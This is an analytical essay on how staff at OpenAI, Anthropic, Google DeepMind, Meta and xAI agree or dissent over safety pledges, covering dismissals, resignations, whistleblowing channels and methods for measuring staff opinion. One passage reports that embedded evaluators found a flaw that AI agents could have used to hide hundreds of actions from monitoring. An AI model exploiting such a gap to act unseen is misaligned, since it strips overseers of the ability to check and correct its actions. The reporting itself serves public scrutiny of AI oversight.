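All three say they never received written reasons. Korbak says a manager told him that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. He described communicating with METR as his job. Balesni says he heard that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to withhold its evidence, such as protecting trade secrets and the privacy of former staff, but withholding it prevents outsiders from testing the company's account.

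Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI might have found real violations while investigating critics more aggressively than it would have investigated other staff. A fair test would be whether it also dismissed employees who shared similar information but hadn't criticised the company, but outsiders don't have the information to make that comparison.

The researchers' earlier public remarks also fit either account. According to Mowshowitz, Balesni wrote while at OpenAI that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. OpenAI tolerated that remark, which is some evidence that it didn't dismiss people just for speaking about danger. But it might have become less tolerant once the arguments were about Astra's secret design and what outsiders could see.

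OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He replied that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Outsiders have reason to ask for evidence because the disputes are similar, but the similarity can't establish what happened in 2026.

### What the researchers asked OpenAI to keep

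The three researchers asked OpenAI to honour Altman's September promise on embedded evaluators and not to use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR. They also asked it to preserve monitorability, meaning people's ability to follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice misbehaviour, and to explain how staff may work with outside safety groups.

A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it, which makes the reply cheap talk in the sense used earlier. OpenAI's later treatment of evaluators is more informative.

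OpenAI and METR signed a new agreement in November, so the researchers' worst fear about METR has not come true. Their fear of narrower access was better founded, since the November terms fall short of what Altman promised. The dismissals may have had nothing to do with that shortfall, because OpenAI had set tight conditions even before Altman made the promise, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had worried about secrets reaching rivals.

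METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each placed one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They received extensive access to code and documents, and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI got a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. The November agreement gives outsiders better terms on disclosure than they had in the summer, because Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

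Apollo's terms also partly meet the request for clearer rules about outside contact, because they cover employees who approach Apollo without OpenAI's approval. The terms are clearer than the situation the researchers described, but they probably don't create the open culture the researchers wanted. OpenAI isn't known to have published general rules for staff who work with outside safety groups.

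### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, two days after news of the dismissals, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped write its current Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He was therefore better placed than most departing staff to compare OpenAI's written commitments with its work.

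Robinson's main complaint was about OpenAI's culture. The company relies on what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appear. Robinson thought this had become too dangerous, and that the company was rushing from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care" he considered necessary. He wanted AI companies to learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which use several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster.

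He also wanted new science before companies built much more capable models. Companies would need to know that such models would make safe choices "when we aren't looking", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. This is a stricter condition than publishing a safety report before a launch, because a company could produce every report its framework required and still not know how its model would behave unobserved.

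Robinson objected that OpenAI waits for problems before it acts. OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It had paused training and held back models in the previous two months, but most of its 2026 pauses followed incidents, so what it said about pausing could be true without answering his objection.

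Robinson considered staying to argue for change but thought the company's pace made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Some readers were suspicious of his timing and wanted people who resign on principle to disclose how many company shares they own and have sold. That would be useful, since leaving is a much smaller sacrifice for someone who is already rich, but it wouldn't show whether his description of OpenAI was accurate.

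Politicians soon took up the same complaints. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep OpenAI's pause in place until there was independent oversight. In November, California sued the company. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

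Bonta's description resembles Robinson's, but it is an accusation in a lawsuit, and no court is known to have ruled on it. If the case continues, the state may be able to demand internal messages, which could show whether many or few employees shared Robinson's concerns.

### When public promises help staff

A public promise lets employees criticise their leaders without first persuading the company to adopt a new principle, because they are asking only that it keep its word. Korbak and his colleagues could cite Altman's own pledge, which made their request hard for OpenAI to reject openly. Jain could likewise cite OpenAI's statement on political groups when he spoke to lawmakers.

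Employees seem to have had more success when the company had to give up little to meet their requests. OpenAI could distance itself from Leading the Future without delaying a model or revealing a secret. Giving a safety team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured, or giving evaluators employee-like access, would have required the company to give up much more, and it delivered less on both than it had led people to expect. There are too few cases to be sure of this pattern, and OpenAI's leaders may have been planning some of the smaller concessions anyway.

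Both sides in these disputes generally said that safety mattered. They disagreed about how quickly to release models, how much computing power safety research should get, which secrets outsiders could see and whether the people in charge were trustworthy. These are disagreements about means, but they aren't minor. A company that values safety but puts the next launch first whenever the two conflict may produce models no safer than those of a company that never claimed to value safety.

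This history fits Cyert and March's view of a company as a coalition better than the idea that everyone in a company shares a single view. Safety staff won some concessions and lost others, and OpenAI's public position changed as the pressure on its leaders changed. Decoupling may still explain particular promises, such as the one on computing power, if the people who controlled the budget never included it in their plans.

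The October dismissals may have made it riskier for staff to press such claims. In June and July, Wolfe, Jain and Cerón Uribe openly opposed a political group that OpenAI's president had funded, and none of them is known to have lost his job over it. After the dismissals, Mowshowitz noticed that current OpenAI employees weren't commenting on the case. They may have been afraid, but they may also have been following legal advice or have known something about the case that outsiders didn't.

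## What is known about agreement inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI?

Outsiders have less evidence about agreement inside these four companies than inside OpenAI. Musk's lawsuit exposed private arguments about frontier AI among OpenAI's leaders, but no lawsuit is known to have done the same at the other four, so most of the evidence about them comes from people who chose to speak.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

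Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In posts on X he made claims about his colleagues' beliefs, their candour and their employers' conduct. The table sets his claims beside the public replies of two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and the company's reply in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

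| Coxon's claim | Current staff | Anthropic's spokesperson |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Hubinger agreed about the danger and put it above 10% "within the next decade"; Marks said it could happen in the next few years | AI brings "unprecedented risks" as well as enormous benefits |
| Executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private | Marks said that more senior staff are generally more concerned | Anthropic has "always been transparent" about the risks |
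| Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is acting responsibly | Hubinger said Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence | Anthropic has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" |

Those who replied to Coxon agreed with him most closely about the danger and least about Anthropic's conduct. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Outsiders can't tell from this which parts Benton accepted.

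Even the agreement about danger is looser than it sounds. "By the end of the decade" means within about four years, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% can also both say that AI "could" kill everyone. The belief isn't unique to Anthropic, either. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI.

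Coxon also told WIRED that his colleagues' "consensus" was that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He said these were literal quotes from people at Anthropic. But he had worked there for only four months, and a new employee mostly hears from his own team and friends. The three colleagues who publicly backed him all work on safety and make up about 0.05% of the staff.

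Coxon's sincerity is easier to establish. He told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He therefore gave up money to leave and gained nothing by talking up the company's value. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it more likely that he meant what he said, but it can't show that he judged his colleagues' opinions correctly.

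The size of his audience doesn't show how much agreement there is inside the companies either. His post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had already made people receptive, and warns that a cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, can make agreement look wider than it is.

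### How staff took the February rewrite

Much less is known about what staff thought when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. The best-known public explanations came from people responsible for the change, such as Holden Karnofsky, who led it, and co-founder Jared Kaplan. Kaplan told TIME that stopping training wouldn't help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". These statements are good evidence of the leaders' reasons, but almost no evidence of how many employees accepted those reasons.

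No employee is known to have resigned over the rewrite. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, left two weeks before it took effect, warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. His letter didn't mention an argument over the policy, though that remark could describe one. He said he wanted to study poetry.

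Coxon joined Anthropic around May, about ten weeks after the company dropped its promise, and told the Wall Street Journal that he had moved there because of its reputation for safety. So at least one recruit who cared a great deal about safety was not put off by the change.

### Where Anthropic's staff can report a breach

Anthropic describes three internal channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, a whistleblower group, the anonymous channel uses NAVEX, a commercial reporting service, and is apparently also open to outside research partners. AIWI also notes that the published rules cover only breaches of the scaling policy, and that other misconduct falls under rules Anthropic hadn't published.

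Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also helps make the final decision on whether a model is safe enough. An employee who thought that decision broke the policy would have been complaining to one of the people who made it. Anthropic revised the reporting rules in February 2026 and published them in March. The new rules add reporting channels and let staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

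No count of staff reports is known. The main published record of non-compliance is Anthropic's October 2024 review of its own conduct, which listed four shortfalls. Besides the late tests and the missing test techniques, Anthropic had replaced some of its tests of model autonomy without changing the policy that specified them, and in one area its tests weren't designed to establish a required safety margin. It judged the risk minimal in every case and didn't say whether an employee's report had revealed any of the shortfalls.

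A count of staff reports would be useful, but a low one would be hard to interpret. Staff might have seen no breaches, not trusted the channel, or raised their concerns elsewhere. One employee has said publicly that he would post such a concern on Slack, and that colleagues occasionally do. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) would be a natural place to publish how many reports the company received, how many it upheld and what it changed as a result. The company plans to publish the document every year. In the foreword, co-founder Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith".

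A channel for reporting breaches also doesn't cover every kind of dissent. An employee who thought the February rewrite was a mistake had no breach to report, because the weaker text had become the policy. Coxon had no breach to report either. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later.

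### Consensus or selection?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that presents itself as the more safety-minded of the two. People who join already know that Anthropic considers AI very dangerous and builds it anyway. Coxon said his former colleagues "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

Nearly all of a company's staff can agree with its strategy even if the company never changed anyone's mind. Suppose 1,000 researchers think AI could kill everyone, and 300 of them believe a careful company should build it first. If 20% of those 300 join such a company and 1% of the other 700 do, it hires 60 supporters of its strategy and 7 opponents. About 90% of its staff then support the strategy, compared with 30% of the 1,000 researchers. If four of the seven opponents soon leave, support rises to 95%.

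Agreement of this kind is real, and it should help Anthropic keep promises that suit its strategy, such as maintaining filters against questions about weapons, but it does little to protect promises that conflict with that strategy. Employees who joined because they think a careful developer must stay at the frontier have a principled reason to drop a pledge to stop development while other companies continue. The February rewrite is what one would expect from such a workforce, although commercial pressure also explains it.

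Coxon's case fits this account. He found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, and he left within months. Hubinger, Marks and Benton fit it less well, because they stayed and spoke. None of them is known to have suffered for it, which is some evidence that staff can criticise the company's prospects openly. They did not attack its decision to keep building, so outsiders don't know how it would treat someone who did.

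Anthropic could find out how much of its consensus comes from selection by asking recruits the same questions before they start and two years later, and by also asking people who turned down its offers. If recruits already agree with the strategy before they start and the people who declined do not, selection is the more likely explanation. If agreement grows over the two years, persuasion or social pressure must explain some of the increase, unless the sceptics have left.

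### Google DeepMind

Google's employees have a longer history of public protest than those of the other three companies, mostly over who uses the company's technology. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon drone project, and around a dozen resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

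Staff later cited that promise to management. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the laboratory, signed an internal letter that TIME reported in August. They argued that military work went against the AI principles, and asked leaders to investigate whether armed forces were using Google's technology, cut off any that were, and create a body to prevent such use in future. Google replied that it was following its principles and that its cloud contract with the Israeli government was not aimed at sensitive military work. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told staff that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Signatories told TIME that they had received no meaningful response.

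Nine months after the letter, Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join a union, partly because of that change.

In April 2024, a month before the DeepMind letter, Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over the Israeli contract, saying they had disrupted its offices. Signing an internal letter was safer than joining a sit-in, but staff still had reason to be careful, so the number of signatures may understate support for the letter.

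Google DeepMind's staff have said almost nothing publicly about its Frontier Safety Framework. The best-known complaint that Google broke a safety commitment came from 60 British politicians. In an August 2025 letter, they accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments. No comparable letter from its employees is known. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, but he said at the time that the company had acted responsibly.

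The signatures of 191 Google employees on the Pacing letter's first day are further evidence of concern about the industry's speed, but they don't show whether the signers think their employer follows its framework.

### Meta

Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the Pacing letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist. Zhao's signature is the strongest evidence about agreement inside Meta.

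Zhao supported developing the tools for a slowdown, while Zuckerberg doubted that a slowdown was necessary. A person could hold both views, wanting the tools as insurance. Both are also compatible with the Accord that Zuckerberg signed, which requires controls and audits but does not set a pace for development. It is not known how far the two men disagree about Meta's own models.

Sixty-two Meta employees signed on the first day. That would be about 2% of an AI division of 3,000 people, similar to the share at Google DeepMind, but less than 0.1% of a company of 70,000. Both headcounts are round numbers for illustration. The choice between them matters so much because most people at Meta don't work on frontier models.

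Outsiders can learn little about Meta's safety pledges from the departures of named employees. The most prominent of these employees, its long-serving chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, left around the end of 2025 to start his own company. He has dismissed fears that AI will destroy humanity and thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, so he didn't leave in protest at a lack of caution.

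Former staff have reason to think that criticising Meta can get them into legal trouble. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, published a critical memoir in 2025, an arbitrator temporarily barred her from promoting it because she had signed a non-disparagement agreement. Her book was mainly about the company's social networks and politics, but an AI researcher with a similar agreement would have reason to fear the same treatment.

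### xAI

Musk has called for caution more often than most chief executives. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and he incorporated xAI the same month. In September 2026 he was among the leaders who said AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). xAI has accepted the Seoul commitments, the safety chapter of the European Code and the Accord.

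Few of his employees have publicly supported or opposed this position. Of the 1,134 names on the first-day copy of the Pacing letter, 1,116 came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so at most 18 came from xAI.

Many people have left xAI, often for unclear reasons. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, and spoke warmly of the company. Robert Keele, its top lawyer, left the same month, mentioning his young children and some "daylight" between his views and Musk's. By February 2026 half of the twelve founders had gone. Musk said a reorganisation to speed up the company had required parting with some people. Former employees told The Verge anonymously that safety was "a dead org" at xAI.

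That remark is serious if true, because someone has to run the tests in xAI's 2025 framework. But the people who made it had left the company, outsiders can't tell how close they were to the safety work, and reporters are more likely to quote a damning phrase than a mild one. Staff may also have to watch what they write. Benjamin De Kraker said he resigned in February 2025 after xAI told him he would lose his job unless he deleted a post ranking one of its models below some rivals. The model was unreleased, so xAI had a commercial reason to object, but an employee with doubts about a safety test might still decide not to voice them.

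### Telling agreement from silence

When few employees object in public, the others may agree with the company, fear the consequences of speaking or not care much. Those who cared may also have already left. An embedded evaluator could separate these explanations by surveying staff, varying who sees the answers, and interviewing people who recently resigned.

A random half of the sample would answer anonymously and the other half under their own names, knowing that managers could see the replies. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

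| Explanation | Anonymous support for the pledge | Support under their own names | Knowledge of the pledge | Views of recent leavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | High | Equally high | Good | Similar to those of current staff |
| Fear | Low | Much higher | Good | Critical, if free to talk |
| Indifference | Mostly "no opinion" | Mostly "no opinion" | Poor | Few mention safety |
| Early exit | High | Equally high | Good | Much more critical than those of current staff |

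Agreement and early exit look the same in the survey, so the interviews are needed to tell them apart. A company can also have all four at once in different departments.

If some employees won't believe a promise of anonymity, the evaluator could use a list experiment. Each person in one random group sees three harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same three plus "I expect this company to break its safety pledge if keeping it becomes expensive". If people in the first group agree with 1.4 statements on average and those in the second with 1.8, about 40% of staff agree with the added statement, and nobody can tell which individuals do. The method is imprecise, and with 400 people in each group the margin of error would be roughly 12 percentage points.

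### Do stronger promises go with more dissent?

The evidence differs so much in kind that a simple count of critics would mislead.

| Company | Main evidence | How much it reveals about agreement with safety pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Named current staff, one detailed resignation, the highest share of Pacing signatures | A moderate amount about belief in danger; little about the February rewrite |
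| Google DeepMind | Staff letters, a union drive, Pacing signatures | A good deal about military work; very little about the safety framework |
| Meta | One senior signature and 61 others | Little |
| xAI | Departures and anonymous former staff | Very little, and mostly from people who left |

OpenAI and Anthropic are best known for their safety promises, and their staff also argue most visibly about safety. This may be partly because both companies employ many people to work on safety and reporters follow them closely. Whether stronger promises go with more visible disagreement also depends on what counts as a strong promise. On paper, Meta's 2025 framework had a firmer rule about stopping development than Anthropic's current policy does, yet Meta's staff have said almost nothing about it.

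Even with perfect measurements, five companies are too few to settle whether promises and dissent are related. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, so if the two were unrelated, their rankings would still match exactly or be exact opposites 1.7% of the time. If we also count rankings with one pair of neighbours out of order, the chance rises to about 8%.

Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. In 2024 DeepMind's staff could argue that military work broke Google's own principles, but Google removed the ban on weapons from those principles in February 2025. Protests should then have faded if the written promise had been the main source of the dissent, but hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed the 2026 letter against the Pentagon's demands. The comparison is imperfect because those demands gave employees a new reason to protest, but deleting the promise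 evidently didn't end the disagreement.
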